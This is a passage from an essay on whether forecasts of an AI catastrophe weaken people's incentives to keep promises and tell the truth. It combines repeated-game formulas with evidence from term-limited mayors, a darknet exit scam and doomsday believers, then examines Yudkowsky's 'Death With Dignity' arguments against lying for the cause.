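Forecasts of catastrophe usually come as a probability within some number of years. To apply the threshold, Ann has to convert hers into a hazard rate, h, which is the chance per unit of time that the end comes, given that it has not come yet. If h is constant, the chance of surviving for t years is exp(−ht), where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. For someone who puts the chance of catastrophe within T years at q,

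h = −ln(1 − q)/T,

where ln is the natural logarithm. A 50% chance within three years, roughly the coin flip that Christiano described for development at full speed, gives a hazard rate of about 0.23 a year. The chance of surviving any given year is then 79%, and the chance of surviving any given month is 98%. A 10% chance within three years gives a rate of about 0.035.

The next table shows how many further dealings Ann can expect at each forecast. She stays honest when n is at least g, so each number is also the largest g at which honesty is in her interest.

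| How often Ann and Ben deal | Further dealings expected, 50% forecast | Further dealings expected, 10% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **Every week** | 225 | 1,480 |
| **Every month** | 51 | 341 |
| **Every year** | 3.8 | 28 |
| **Every three years** | 1 | 9 |

If they deal every month, a single betrayal would have to gain Ann 51 times the value of a normal month's cooperation to be worthwhile, even at the gloomier forecast. Colleagues, regular suppliers, and journalists with sources they call every week therefore still have nearly as much reason to be honest, because a cheat can take advantage of a partner only once before the partner responds. The risk of betrayal rises far more for large, infrequent agreements. Two governments that renegotiate a treaty every three years can expect only one more round, and if either would gain more by breaking the treaty than a full term of cooperation is worth,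 the treaty is no longer self-enforcing.

### When a broken promise takes time to discover

So far we have assumed that Ben notices at once when Ann cheats, but often he wouldn't. If a company promises to publish a safety report by June, everyone can see in July whether it did, but if it promises to devote a fifth of its computing power to safety research, outsiders may not learn for years that it is using much less. The detection lag, L, is the time between a lie or broken promise and its discovery by those who could punish it.

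Suppose Ann gets 1 a year from cooperating with Ben, and 1 + g a year while her cheating goes undetected. Ben finds out after L years, and from then on she gets nothing.

1. If she keeps faith, she can expect 1/h in total, because 1/h is the average number of years until the end. At the 50% forecast that is 4.3 years.
2. If she cheats, she can expect (1 + g)(1 − exp(−hL))/h, since she collects only until Ben finds out or the end comes.
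3. Keeping faith is at least as good if

exp(−hL) ≥ g/(1 + g).

The left-hand side is the chance that the world survives until Ben finds out. It replaces δ, so a long detection lag makes frequent dealings count as one long round. Even if Ann and Ben speak every day, they are in the same position as the governments that meet every three years if he can discover her breach only after three years.

| Chance of catastrophe within three years | Longest lag at which honesty pays, g = 1 | Longest lag at which honesty pays, g = 3 |
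|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 3 years | 15 months |
| **10%** | 19.7 years | 8.2 years |

At a forecast risk of 10% per year, almost any breach that is ever discovered would be discovered soon enough to deter Ann. At 50%, many real secrets would stay hidden too long for the prospect of discovery to deter her. Inspection, or anything else that shortens the time to discovery, can make up for a higher risk per year.

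If Ann also thinks it equally likely that Ben has been cheating her from the start, the stricter threshold applies. With the 50% forecast and ℓ equal to g, the longest tolerable lag then falls to 21 months when g is 1 and to 8 months when g is 3.

Real detection lags are also unpredictable. A whistleblower may come forward next week or never. If there is a constant chance per year, λ, that Ben finds out, cheating is worth (1 + g)/(λ + h) to Ann, and she keeps faith if

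λ ≥ gh.

If g is 1, discovery has to be at least as likely as the catastrophe in any given year, and if g is 3, at least three times as likely.

Game theorists have shown that delay alone does not make cooperation impossible. The folk theorem of repeated games states, roughly, that players who care enough about the future can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than the worst payoff the others could force on them. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, extended it to cases where players learn what others did after a random delay. But the theorem assumes patient players, and someone with a high hazard rate behaves like an impatient one. A lag that would do little harm to cooperation in ordinary times can therefore do much more before an expected catastrophe.

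### A single lie

Many lies bring one gain instead of a steady income. A researcher might exaggerate a result to win a grant, for example, and lose everyone's trust when the exaggeration comes out. Suppose the lie brings a gain of G at once, and others' cooperation is worth c a year until they discover it L years later. If the end comes first, the liar loses nothing. The expected loss is therefore c/h, the value of all future cooperation, multiplied by the chance of surviving until discovery. Honesty pays if

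G < c·exp(−hL)/h.

The table shows how much a lie would have to bring in before it paid someone whose good name is worth $100,000 a year.

| Time until discovery | 50% chance of catastrophe within three years | 10% chance within three years |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | $433,000 | $2.8 million |
| **1 year** | $344,000 | $2.7 million |
| **3 years** | $216,000 | $2.6 million |
| **10 years** | $43,000 | $2.0 million |

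When others discover a lie at once, the liar's expected loss is about seven times lower under the 50% forecast than under the 10% forecast. When discovery takes ten years, it is about 47 times lower. The expected catastrophe shortens the period in which the liar would suffer and also makes that period less likely to begin. A person who expects catastrophe soon therefore has the weakest selfish reason to avoid lies that would take a decade to expose, such as a false claim about the long-term effects of a policy.

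The figures in the right-hand column are somewhat too high for a real person, because the formula adds up losses over decades, and a real person will retire or die of something else in that time.

### What the formulas leave out

The most important simplification is the assumption that the risk per year stays constant. Two people can both put the chance of catastrophe within three years at 50% but disagree about how that risk changes over time, so one may have much more of a future to protect than the other.

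One of them may think the danger is growing. Suppose this person expects a 10% risk in the first year, then a higher, constant rate that brings the total risk to 50% by the end of year three and continues after that. The hazard rate almost triples after the first year, from 0.11 to 0.29. With g equal to 1, the longest detection lag at which honesty is the better choice falls from three years to about two years and five months.

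The other person may see advanced AI as a dangerous period that humanity will either survive or not. If they have 40 working years ahead and expect the risk to vanish after the third year, they can still expect to benefit from others' trust for about 21 more years, compared with about four under a constant hazard rate. If a lie came out after three years, they would lose, on average, the benefit of 18.5 years of trust instead of about two. As long as they would still need other people's trust after the dangerous period, even a 50% chance that civilisation will not survive leaves them with a strong selfish reason to be honest.

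Relationships also end for ordinary reasons. If Ann already has a hazard rate of 0.2 a year of losing touch with Ben, perhaps because people in their field often change jobs, the longest lag with g equal to 1 is 3.5 years before she considers any catastrophe. Adding the 50% forecast reduces it to about 19 months. The forecast still shortens the lag, but by less than it would for partners who otherwise expected to deal with each other forever. Interest rates and impatience have the same effect, since each adds to h.

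Growth has the opposite effect. If the value of cooperating rises by 10% a year, as it might in a booming industry, Ann can subtract about 0.1 from her hazard rate. At the 50% forecast, her future cooperation is then worth about 7.6 times this year's instead of 4.3. But the temptation to cheat may grow too, and if Ann expects a much larger gain from cheating later, she may stay honest until then and then cheat.

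The formulas also assume that someone who cheats loses all future cooperation but faces no other penalty. In practice, partners sometimes forgive, particularly when they have nobody else to turn to, which makes cheating more attractive. Courts can reduce the incentive to cheat by taking away the gains or imposing a fine.

### Whose belief counts

In these formulas, h is Ann's belief about the end, whether or not she is right. Dal Bó notes that the weight players give to the future includes their beliefs about whether they will meet again. In a side experiment, 93% of people guessed the average length of a randomly ending game correctly or guessed too low, so any errors were mostly underestimates. If Ann overestimates the risk of catastrophe, some unprofitable lies will look profitable to her, and she will probably still be around to face the consequences.

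Ben's belief matters because it affects whether he will cheat first. Suppose they deal once a year, with g and ℓ both equal to 3. Ann holds the 50% forecast, so she expects 3.8 further dealings. By the earlier formula, p = ℓ/(n − g + ℓ), she should keep faith only if she is at least 78% confident in Ben. If Ben holds the 10% forecast, he expects 28 further dealings and needs only 11% confidence in her. That gives him a strong reason to keep faith, and if Ann knows his forecast, she can be fairly sure he will.

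If Ben comes to share her forecast, he also needs to be 78% confident, and each of them then depends on someone who has as little to lose as they do.

Ben's belief also affects how he responds if Ann cheats. He has reason to stop trusting a known cheat whatever he believes about the catastrophe, because she might cheat him again next week. But some punishments take money or effort now and benefit him only later, by deterring others. He might sue her, for example, or refuse to work with her when nobody else can do the job as well. He may not bother with these punishments if he expects the catastrophe within three years, but if he doubts it, the later benefits matter to him as much as ever.

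Someone who expects catastrophe soon but lives among sceptics therefore faces nearly the usual penalties for cheating, because their employer, their customers and the courts all expect to be there in ten years and will punish it accordingly. The believer can discount a penalty only by the chance of not living to suffer it. At the 50% forecast, a penalty due in a year keeps 79% of its deterrent effect. Trust is in more danger in a small group whose members all expect the catastrophe and deal mainly with one another, because each has less to lose by cheating, less reason to punish a cheat, and more reason to worry that the others will cheat.

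## How people have behaved when they expected an end

Cheating in a laboratory game gains a person a few dollars at most. The temptations are larger outside the laboratory, but the evidence is less clear. Politicians and traders often reach the end of their own dealings while everyone else carries on, and they seem to cheat more when they do. An end that everyone shares is more like a catastrophe, but few researchers have studied one, and those who did mostly measured something other than cheating.

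### When one party leaves and the world goes on

Brazil's term limits provide the best evidence. Since 1997, the constitution has allowed mayors two consecutive four-year terms, so they can usually seek re-election after their first term but not after their second. In 2003, the federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how each had spent federal money since 2001. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, Ferraz and Finan (2011) used the audit reports on 476 municipalities to calculate how much of the audited money involved rigged contracts, diverted funds or inflated invoices.

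The share of money lost to corruption was 5.5% under first-term mayors and 7.4% under second-term mayors. After adjusting for differences between mayors and between towns, Ferraz and Finan estimated the gap at 2.7 percentage points, or about $55,000 for an average town. Their model resembles the theory of Kreps and colleagues in that a corrupt mayor who wants a second term imitates an honest one during the first.

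Second-term mayors differ from first-term mayors in other ways, however. They have won twice, so they may be abler politicians, and they have had longer to learn how to steal. Ferraz and Finan tested these explanations with narrower comparisons:

- In 328 towns where the previous mayor had run again, they allowed for the margin of victory, in effect comparing mayors who had barely won with newcomers who had barely beaten one. The gap was between 2.8 and 4.7 points, depending on the method, though not every estimate was statistically significant.
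- Compared with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election, and so were probably just as able, second-term mayors were more corrupt by 4 points.
- Compared with first-term mayors who had held the office in an earlier decade, they were more corrupt by 3.8 points.

Some violations are hard for voters to see, such as accepting bids from too few firms or spending a health grant on teachers' salaries. First-term and second-term mayors committed these about equally often. If second-term mayors were just more practised at breaking rules, they should have committed more of these violations. The result also fits the earlier argument about detection lags, because an election can deter a mayor only from violations that voters will discover before they vote.

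The gap was almost 10 points in towns with no local newspaper or radio station and only 1.4 points elsewhere. Ferraz and Finan suggest that where voters can easily tell who is corrupt, a corrupt mayor gains little by pretending to be honest, and few corrupt mayors survive to a second term. This would narrow the gap even though press scrutiny gives mayors more reason to behave before an election. Only about 80 of the towns lacked local media, so the larger figure is rough.

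The size of the overall effect is less certain than its direction. An earlier version of the study, *Electoral Accountability and Corruption in Local Governments* (Ferraz and Finan, 2007), reported that mayors in their final term misappropriated 57% more. The averages in the published version imply about 35% more. Even under second-term mayors, auditors found no corruption in more than 92% of the money they checked. Some of those mayors still had a selfish reason to behave, because prosecutors could charge them and the law let them run again after sitting out a term. About 12% of them won the office back in 2008.

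The audits covered spending from 2001 to 2003, so the extra corruption began before the mayors' last months in office. Voters can respond only at an election, so each four-year term is a single round, and a second-term mayor is in the last round from the first day.

Customers of illegal online markets have no courts to turn to, so they depend much more on the reputation of whoever runs the site. In 2014 and early 2015, two sites, Evolution and Agora, handled more than 90% of the online trade in illegal drugs. Buyers and sellers kept bitcoins in accounts on the site, and a buyer could have the site hold a payment until the goods arrived. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (Eschenbaum and Liebert, 2021) describes how Evolution's administrators blocked withdrawals in mid-March 2015, blaming technical difficulties. Traders seem to have taken two or three days to realise that something was wrong. Within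 a week the site was offline, and the administrators had taken about 130,000 bitcoins, then worth some $34 million.

Evolution's administrators emptied the market's accounts, which traders call an exit scam. It surprised traders because Evolution was the largest market and had a reputation for stability and professionalism, which presumably helped to fill those accounts. The money in them on one day may have been worth more to the administrators than years of fees, so this is a real example of a large temptation bringing betrayal forward.

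Brazilian law set the mayors' last day, but Evolution's administrators chose their own. It is therefore hard to tell whether the administrators stole because the end was near or closed the market so that they could steal. They may also have doubted that they would collect fees for many more years, because the FBI had seized the servers of many rival markets four months earlier.

Agora's administrators had the same opportunity to keep users' money in August 2015, when they closed their site over security concerns. *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs* (2017) reports that they returned the money to sellers and buyers. They may have been more honest than Evolution's administrators, but they had also described the closure as temporary, and if they hoped to reopen, they still had a reputation to protect.

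Ordinary sellers may let their standards slip before they leave a market. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010) found that eBay sellers received more negative feedback just before they left than over their careers as a whole. A seller who plans to leave has less reason to pack carefully or describe goods accurately. But bad reviews could also drive sellers out, and the paper found that sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave.

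Their evidence on what happens after a seller's first bad review is easier to interpret. The seller's weekly sales went from growing by 5% to shrinking by 8%, and later bad reviews arrived 25% faster than the first. A summary from NYU Stern attributes the faster arrival to sellers making less effort once their reputation is worth less. To check that buyers hadn't just become harsher, the researchers had a student compare each seller's first two negative comments without knowing which came first. The student judged the second nastier in 51% of cases, about what chance would produce. Although the sellers had not reached an end, their reputation had lost some of its future value, as it would if they expected a catastrophe.

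### When everyone expects the same end

Whether people cheat when they expect a common end depends first on whether they believe in it firmly enough to act on it. Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster in California, announced that the saved would rise to heaven on 21 May 2011, and that everyone else would suffer for five months before God destroyed the world. His network, Family Radio, spent tens of millions of dollars publicising the date.

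In the two weeks before Family Radio's predicted end of the world, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues offered 23 of its members a choice between $5 at once and a larger sum in four weeks, after the predicted date (*The Economics of Faith*, 2012). They made the same offer to 29 Seventh-day Adventists, who hold similar beliefs about judgment but set no date for it. Participants marked which sums, up to $500, they would rather wait for. Coin tosses then decided whether the choice would count, and a random draw decided which sum was on offer.

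The typical Adventist was willing to wait for $7. All but one of the Family Radio members turned down every sum below $500, and the exception wanted $200. Suppose the two groups were equally patient, so that both valued a dollar in four weeks at 5/7 of a dollar now. Someone who won't wait for less than $500 must then put the chance that the money will be of any use at no more than

5 / (500 × 5/7) = 1.4%.

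These believers were therefore at least 98.6% sure of the prophecy. If the chance of another round is 1.4%, the formula g ≤ δ/(1 − δ) implies that honesty is worthwhile only when the extra gain from cheating is less than about 1.4% of the value of a round of cooperation. Breaking almost any promise would bring a larger gain than that.

The experiment could not show whether the believers broke any promises. It measured how little they valued money after the date, which reflects both ordinary impatience and belief in the prophecy. The sample was also small and selective. About half of the people who read the consent form declined to take part, some because the task looked like gambling or work on the Sabbath.

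Camping's followers also had a selfish reason not to cheat, because they thought that God was about to judge them and would punish dishonesty. The plague that Thucydides described gave people no such reason, since it killed the honest and the dishonest alike. We can therefore learn little from the followers' conduct about how people behave when they expect a catastrophe of that kind. Reports from the time describe followers who emptied their bank accounts or wound down their businesses, but the money and businesses were their own. On an online forum about the prophecy, members mostly wrote about faith and hope and said goodbye to one another.

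When nothing happened, believers on the forum began to move the date. Two hours after the predicted moment, the moderator argued that Camping had misread the time and that the event would come at midnight in Jerusalem. The idea soon drew support in eight other posts. When midnight passed, someone pointed out that nobody had allowed for daylight saving time. A failed forecast may not restore the incentive to be honest, because a person who expected the end today may expect it tomorrow instead.

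Data from online games come closer to measuring bad behaviour before an end that everyone faces. The Korean company XLGames ran a test version of its fantasy game ArcheAge for 11 weeks, until February 2012, and then deleted every character and everything the players had earned. *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped* (Kang, Blackburn and colleagues, 2017) analyses 275 million records of what 81,174 players did. Its title comes from a saying, often attributed to Martin Luther, about planting an apple tree even if the world were to end tomorrow.

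On their last day, the players took on fewer quests and did less to strengthen their characters, because such work brings benefits only later. But Kang and colleagues found no general breakdown of order. They had expected players to spend their money as the end approached, as the Athenians did, but spending held steady or fell slightly. The tone of public chat stayed mildly cheerful.

The clearest antisocial act in the data is murder, which in ArcheAge means killing a character of one's own race and brings penalties. Murders rose relative to permitted killings in the last third of the test, though the ratio had been even higher at the beginning. Only 334 players, 0.4% of everyone who took part, committed a murder in the final two weeks, although the proportion among those still playing must have been higher. One cluster of these players murdered far more often as the end approached, while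 others had been violent all along.

Kang and colleagues also compared players who stayed until the deletion with players who had quit earlier. For each person, they looked for actions whose frequency on the last day of play was more than two standard deviations above that person's average. Killing other players ranked sixth among these actions for those who quit early and 48th for those who stayed. Those who stayed sent and received more mail, traded more items and formed more groups.

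People who left the game alone behaved worse than those who stayed until it ended, although in theory a shared end should damage trust more than one person's departure. Those who left had chosen to, often because they had lost interest in the game, and they may have stopped caring about the other players too. Those who stayed were probably the most attached to the game. The comparison therefore can't show whether sharing the end made anyone kinder.

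Kang and colleagues argue that people behave in online games much as they do elsewhere, though they concede that the match is imperfect. The match is poor for questions of trust. Robbing another player on the last day brought nothing of lasting value, since the company was about to delete the loot too. In the terms used earlier, g was close to zero, and good behaviour is weak evidence of trust when there is so little to gain by cheating. Friends could also expect to meet again after the deletion, since XLGames held a fifth closed test, then an open one, and then launched the game. Still, most people did not turn on one another when the penalties lapsed, which suggests that penalties were not their main reason for behaving well. The study does not show how they would have acted if they had had something lasting to gain.

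### Sinking ships

On a sinking ship, breaking the rules can save a person's life. In 2010 the economists Bruno Frey, David Savage and Benno Torgler compared the Titanic, which sank in 1912, with the Lusitania, which a torpedo sank in 1915. On the Titanic, about 70% of women and children survived but only 20% of men. On the Lusitania, as Science News described it, healthy young men scrambled to the lifeboats and left women and children to drown. The Titanic took 2 hours and 40 minutes to sink, while the Lusitania took 18 minutes. Torgler argued that time was the key factor, because people in an extreme situation fall back on instinct first and on social norms only later.

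According to this explanation, people become more selfish the less time they have left because they panic. This has little to do with the last-period effect, in which people act selfishly because they reason that nobody will be around to punish them.

Two ships are also too few to establish a pattern, and a larger sample does not support this one. *Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters* (Elinder and Erixson, 2012) covers more than 15,000 people in 18 shipwrecks between 1852 and 2011. Women were clearly more likely than men to survive in only two of them, the Titanic and the Birkenhead, a British troopship. In the 16 wrecks other than the Titanic and the Lusitania, 17.9% of women survived, compared with 34.6% of men. Women did no better, relative to men, on ships that sank slowly than on ships that sank quickly.

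An order from the captain to save women and children first did seem to help. Elinder and Erixson estimate that it raised women's survival by 9.6 percentage points relative to men's, though captains gave it on only five of the 18 ships. One of the five was the Lusitania, so an order was not always enough. On the Titanic, officers reportedly shot at men who disobeyed. Frey, Savage and Torgler (2009), in *Surviving the Titanic Disaster*, likewise describe that sinking as a rare, well-documented case in which people enforced social norms. The most famous example of restraint among people facing death may therefore owe a good deal to punishment that could be carried out before the ship sank.

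Crews have a duty to get passengers off safely, so their conduct is the nearest thing here to a broken promise. Crew members were 18.7 percentage points more likely to survive than passengers, and only nine of 16 captains went down with their ships. But crews also know their way around a ship and hear early how serious the danger is, so some of them would have had a better chance of surviving even while doing their duty. The figures for men and women are similarly hard to interpret, because survival depends on strength, clothing and the ability to swim as well as on who let others go first.

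A shipwreck is not really an end that everyone shares, either. The people on board were trying to escape, and survivors went home to families, reporters and courts who could ask how they had done it.

Research on other disasters is more encouraging. The US military funded much of the early work, and its officials assumed that civilians under stress would panic and turn aggressive, according to *Altruism and its relationship to resilience during disaster*. Later studies mostly found otherwise. *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* reviews several of them. After Hurricane Katrina in New Orleans in 2005, people mainly helped one another, although the media widely reported the opposite. A tsunami appeared to have increased trust five years later, and an analysis of 16 papers found that people affected by war behaved more generously in experimental games. However,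 all of these people had survived and needed their neighbours' help to rebuild. The theory predicts that people should benefit from cooperating in those circumstances.

### Why the evidence on a common end is thin

The table sets out what people in each case could gain by cheating and who could still punish them.

| Who faced the end | What they could gain by cheating | Who could still punish them |
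|---|---|---|
| **Second-term mayors** | Money to keep | Prosecutors, but not voters |
| **Evolution's administrators** | $34 million to keep | Police, if they could identify them |
| **ArcheAge players** | Items due for deletion | Other players, if they met again |
| **Camping's followers** | Not tested | God, as they believed |
| **People on sinking ships** | Their lives | Officers at once, survivors and courts later |

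For someone who expects a worldwide catastrophe in a few years, the gain from cheating would be real but short-lived, and few people or institutions would be left to punish it afterwards. No study here combines those conditions, so there is no direct evidence on whether people break more promises when they expect a common end. The mayors' corruption and the theft at Evolution are better evidence of cheating than anything on shared ends, but applying them to a catastrophe requires assuming that people who face an end together would behave similarly. They might feel a loyalty to one another that a departing mayor does not feel towards voters. Or they might cheat more than the mayors did because, unlike the mayors, they would not have to fear prosecutors.

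The ends in these studies were also far more certain than most forecasts of catastrophe. Second-term mayors knew the date they would leave office. Camping's followers valued a payment of $500 in four weeks at no more than $5 today, a discount of at least 99%. Someone who sees a 50% chance of catastrophe within three years, spread evenly over that time, should discount the same payment by less than 2% for the risk that the world will end before it arrives.

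## When trust is needed to prevent the catastrophe

So far, nothing Ann and Ben did has affected whether the catastrophe comes. But many people who fear an AI disaster think that governments, developers and researchers could still prevent it by working together. If cheating makes that cooperation less likely, it makes the catastrophe more likely. Someone who wants the world to survive then has a reason to be honest that stays just as strong when the outlook is bleak.

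### Two people who expect the worst

Suppose Ann can tell a lie that will earn her $100,000 now, and there is a 50% chance that someone will expose it. If the world survives, exposure would cost her $1 million in lost work. She cares only about money. If she thinks the world has a 90% chance of surviving, she expects to lose 0.9 × 0.5 × $1 million = $450,000 by lying, so she stays honest. If she thinks the chance is 10%, she expects to lose only $50,000, which is less than the lie would earn her, so she lies.

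Carla cares only about whether humanity survives. She is thinking of inventing a statistic to frighten a government into regulating AI. She believes the lie would add 1 percentage point to the chance of survival if it stayed hidden. If someone exposed it, it would take away 5 points, because officials would stop believing true warnings as well. If x is the chance of exposure, the lie changes the chance of survival by

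(1 − x) × 1 − x × 5 = 1 − 6x

percentage points. It helps only if x is below one in six.

| Expected result of lying, with a 50% chance of exposure | World 90% likely to survive | World 10% likely to survive |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | Loses $350,000 | Gains $50,000 |
| **Carla** | Survival 2 points less likely | Survival 2 points less likely |

The overall probability of doom does not affect Carla's calculation. A fall in the chance of survival from 90% to 88% means 160 million more deaths in expectation, and so does a fall from 10% to 8%.

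Her two estimates might depend on the outlook, since a lie can't take 5 points away from a 1% chance of survival. One way to allow for this is to suppose that the gain and the loss each multiply the odds of survival by a fixed factor, however bad things are. Starting from 50%, a gain of 1 point multiplies the odds by 1.04 and a loss of 5 points multiplies them by 0.82. If the same factors apply when the chance of survival is 1%, the highest tolerable chance of exposure rises only slightly, from 17% to 18%.

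Most people are partly like Ann and partly like Carla. Ann also wants to live, but that gives her much reason to keep a promise only if her own conduct can noticeably change the odds of survival. Suppose breaking a promise would cut humanity's chance of survival by one in a million. If Ann valued her life at $10 million, avoiding that risk would be worth only $10 to her. Carla would count the same risk as 8,000 expected deaths. Fear for their own lives is therefore a strong reason for honesty only for the few people who have a lot of influence over the outcome, such as the head of a leading AI company.

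### When cheating damages the future itself

In the ordinary repeated game, Ben has to notice that Ann has cheated before he can punish her. If cheating also makes the world worse, she suffers for it even when nobody finds out. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) analyses a game of this kind. In each round, a player can give up an amount c to give the other player a benefit, which is b₁ when the world is in a good state and a smaller b₂ when it is in a degraded one. The next round takes place in the good state if both players cooperate and in the degraded state if either cheats.

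Suppose Ann and Ben have a policy of cooperating in both states and never punishing each other. If she cheats once, she saves c now but receives b₂ instead of b₁ in the next round. Let γ be the weight she gives to the next round compared with this one, which includes the chance that there will be a next round. She does better to cooperate if

γ > c/(b₁ − b₂).

If c is 1, b₁ is 4 and b₂ is 2, γ must be above 50% for cooperation to last. If both players instead stopped cooperating for good once the world had degraded, the threshold would fall to c/b₁, or 25%, so punishment by a partner still makes cooperation easier to sustain. The damage must also be large enough to outweigh what cheating saves. With b₂ at 3.5, Ann would save 1 by cheating and lose only 0.5 later, so without punishment, no amount of concern for the future would keep her cooperating.

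This helps only if cheating causes the damage. Someone who thinks the world will end whatever anyone does has a low γ, so the basic model applies to them.

*Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020) studied a group that can prevent an environmental collapse by cooperating. When the collapse was severe and distant enough, sufficient concern for the future could make cooperation each member's best choice, whatever the others did. In other conditions, even strong concern did not have this effect. Climate change fits the first case better than a disaster expected within three years does.

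In experiments with real money, people often fail to prevent a loss they could easily have avoided. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a game in which six people each received €40 and had ten rounds to pay a total of €120 into a common fund. They kept the money they had left if they reached the target, but otherwise lost all of it with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

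When the chance of loss was 90%, members of a group that shared the cost equally kept €20 each, while members of a group that paid nothing could expect to keep €4. Yet only about half of the groups reached the target. A player's best choice depended on what the others paid, because someone who paid €20 into a group that then failed could expect to keep only €2, less than if they had paid nothing. A group could therefore fail because its members doubted one another, even if they all wanted to prevent the loss.

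*Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about a model in which people's conduct and the risk affect each other. Greater danger generally encourages cooperation, the opposite of the last-period effect. But a population in which everyone cheats and the danger is at its maximum can also be stable, because one person who starts to cooperate achieves very little.

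### Reasoning from the worlds that survive

Carla can also start with the futures she hopes for and ask what people in them would have needed. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the leading developers and governments will at some point be willing to halt the most dangerous work. If they are, humanity has a 50% chance of surviving if they trust safety researchers then, and a 10% chance if they don't. If they are never willing, the chance is 2%.

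If researchers keep their reputation, the total chance of survival is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 2% = 11.6%. If they lose it, the total is 3.6%. Carla's reputation will probably turn out to be useless, because there is an 80% chance that the opening never comes. But the opening comes in 86% of the futures in which researchers keep their reputation and humanity survives, so her reputation is valuable in most of the futures she is trying to bring about.

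Yudkowsky made an argument of this kind on 1 April 2022, in a post titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation he co-founded that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The title was an April Fool's joke, but the argument was serious. Jeffrey Ladish recalled in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* that he had heard Yudkowsky make basically all of the same points on other days of the year.

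Yudkowsky thought humanity was almost certain not to survive. People who agreed with him would struggle to stay motivated, because even doubling the chance of survival would leave it near 0%. He suggested that they aim instead for humanity to die with more dignity, which he measured by the log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and taking the logarithm makes every doubling of the odds count equally. A project therefore earns one unit of dignity whether it raises the chance of survival from 50% to 67% or from 0.01% to 0.02%.

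One commenter pointed out that maximising log odds can lead to bad decisions about gambles. Consider a plan that is equally likely to leave the chance of survival at 0.1% or at 1%. The average chance is 0.55%, better than a certain 0.5%. But the plan's average log odds correspond to a chance of only about 0.32%, so someone maximising dignity would reject it for the certain 0.5%. Yudkowsky replied that log odds were a short-term guide for people who expect many more chances to improve the odds. He agreed that the probability of survival is what counts in the long run.

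Most of the post answers imagined questions from a desperate reader, several of them about breaking ordinary rules. The reader asked whether it would be better to lie to keep people calm or raise money for the cause. Yudkowsky answered that if good people lie, nobody can learn anything from what they say, and they can no longer coordinate with others or even among themselves. He thought that if humanity survived, it would be because an unexpected hope appeared and people were ready to act on it together. Anyone who had spent years deceiving the others would have no time to win back their trust.

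A fairly small number of liars could make warnings much less credible. Suppose researchers have many occasions to sound an alarm, and the emergency is real in 10% of them. If all the researchers are honest, every alarm is true. If 30% of them would sound it whether or not there was an emergency, only 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 27% of alarms are true. Officials would then have good reason to ignore a warning, even though most researchers were honest.

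Yudkowsky also warned against pretending that a scheme will work on the grounds that everyone is dead if it doesn't. People rarely stop at one such assumption. Someone who makes three, each with a 20% chance of being true, is preparing for a world with a 0.8% chance of existing. Carla's reasoning above avoids this mistake because she asks what would help if the opening came but still believes it probably won't.

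He also made an argument that did not depend on trust, asking why anyone would give up their ethics for a plan that would fail anyway. He added that this made him relatively safe to be around while everything looked hopeless, but conceded that the question might be debatable if breaking a rule really would save the world. His restraint therefore depended partly on his pessimism, and people with more hope may feel more temptation. A small improvement in the log odds of survival raises the probability about 25 times as much when it starts at 50% as when it starts at 1%. Someone who thinks that saving enough lives could outweigh the wrong of lying is therefore more likely to lie when the chance of survival seems even than when survival seems hopeless.

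### Playing to your outs

Ladish accepted Yudkowsky's strategy but found the talk of dying demotivating. His alternative comes from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, where an "out" is a card that could still let a losing player win. A player with 30 cards left to draw from, two of which could win the game, should plan for drawing one of those two rather than try to lose by less.

In AI safety, he wrote, playing to your outs might mean spending most of your time looking for outs, such as promising research ideas or policies that would allow more time. He also wrote that the phrase doesn't justify carrying out bad plans, and that most crazy or violent plans are unlikely to work.

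Some readers thought the comparison undermined that caution. Card players know what is in the deck, but nobody has a list of all the ways humanity might survive. A person who commits fraud to pay for the one solution they can see may ruin three others they haven't noticed. One commenter added that it is much easier to invent a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so a few people inspired to do something reckless could outweigh many inspired to do something useful.

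Ladish replied that he worried more about the shortage of good plans. But he granted that Yudkowsky's framing was better for discouraging unethical conduct, and said he agreed with everything Yudkowsky had written on that subject.

### Breaking rules for a tiny gain

Another commenter rejected the whole approach. They wrote that nobody will be left to care about dignity if humanity dies out, so people should break any moral rule if doing so improves the odds of survival by even one in 100,000.

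If the improvement is real, the commenter's argument is hard to answer on its own terms, since an improvement of one in 100,000 is worth 80,000 lives today and perhaps far more in the future. The reply was that most people cannot estimate such small effects, and often believe they are helping when they are doing harm.

Carla would need to know the chance of exposure very precisely. If it is 16.65%, her lie improves the chance of survival by exactly one in 100,000. At 16.67%, the lie achieves nothing, and at 18%, it does 80 times as much harm as the commenter's gain would do good. No one can estimate the chance of exposure to within a fiftieth of a percentage point.

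Not every small gain is the difference between two large effects, and honest plans can backfire too. Errors that are equally likely in both directions would be no reason to prefer honesty if people chose plans at random, but desperate people choose the plan that looks best, which is often one they have overestimated. Suppose someone considers 20 deceptive schemes that would each lower the chance of survival by 1 percentage point, and misjudges each by about a point in either direction. The best-looking scheme will typically appear to raise the chance by about 0.9 points. The more such schemes people consider, the better the most overestimated one will look.

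People can also be biased in the opposite direction. Another commenter suspected that people who talk about unintended consequences are sometimes just looking for reasons to keep rules they like, and stop once they have found enough. Someone who concludes in every case that honesty has the best consequences probably isn't calculating the consequences.

One commenter was willing to break any rule, and Yudkowsky asked how likely their proposals were to succeed. These included widespread propaganda and measures to set computer chips back by several years. The commenter admitted being poorly calibrated on chances below 1% and agreed that the odds were low. Yudkowsky answered that people in that position should at least avoid damaging the reputations of those still gathering resources and watching for a better opportunity.

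### When the forecast is wrong

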